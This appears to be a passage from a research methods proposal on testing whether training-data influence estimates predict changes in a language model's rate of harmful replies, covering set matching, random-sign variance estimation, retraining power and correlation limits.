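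The sets should also match in length, source, topic and how well the model already predicts them. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, choosing 1,000 examples by raw influence without this matching took all of them from a collection of math problems and none from a collection of general instructions, in all three seeds. The resulting models reached 26.3% accuracy on math, compared with 38.9% for models trained on randomly chosen examples. Adding a set with the highest average influences and a set chosen at random would help to interpret a null result.

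A researcher who already suspects that feedback and disputes differ doesn't need the whole matrix for this. One replay through training gives each document's average influence, and a second shows how that influence differs between the two groups. One forward pass per set, as in Chen and colleagues' projection method, is then enough to predict the change on every prompt, including prompts that weren't used to choose the documents.

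The researcher can look for splits without first naming the groups by giving each prompt a random sign and computing the signed sum of the rows. For each document, the expected square of this sum is its column's energy. Averaging the squares over 20 replays, each with new random signs, estimates that energy with a standard error of at most about 32%, which is enough to find documents with a large spread. The researcher would then need more replays to find which of these documents share a pattern.

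The retraining should use different seeds from the ones used to choose the documents. For each set, the researcher would subtract the change on disputes from the change on feedback, which removes any effect common to all prompts. If the set is large enough to move this difference by twice its standard deviation between runs, about six runs with the set and six without it give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The log-odds of fixed replies are a better measurement than sampled replies, because with 100 sampled replies per prompt, a harmful rate near 7.6% has a standard error of 2.7 points, which is too coarse for comparing most individual prompts.

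The main result would be a plot of predicted against observed change, with one point per prompt. A slope near 1 means the influences have the right size as well as the right sign. Noise from training keeps the correlation below 1. If half the variance in the observed changes is noise, even perfect predictions would reach a correlation of only 0.71.

If the split set moves the two groups apart as predicted and the flat set doesn't, then the averages were hiding real effects. If the causes are diffuse, few documents will have a large spread, and deleting the documents with the highest averages will do little more than deleting random ones. Large changes that don't follow the predictions would mean that the influence estimates had failed, and would favor neither explanation.

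A partial version of this test needs no new training, because Xiao and Aranguri already have retrained models and 100 replies to each of 120 requests. They could compute a vector for each request, add up its cosine similarities with the pairs they removed, and check whether the rate of harmful replies fell most for the requests with the highest totals.
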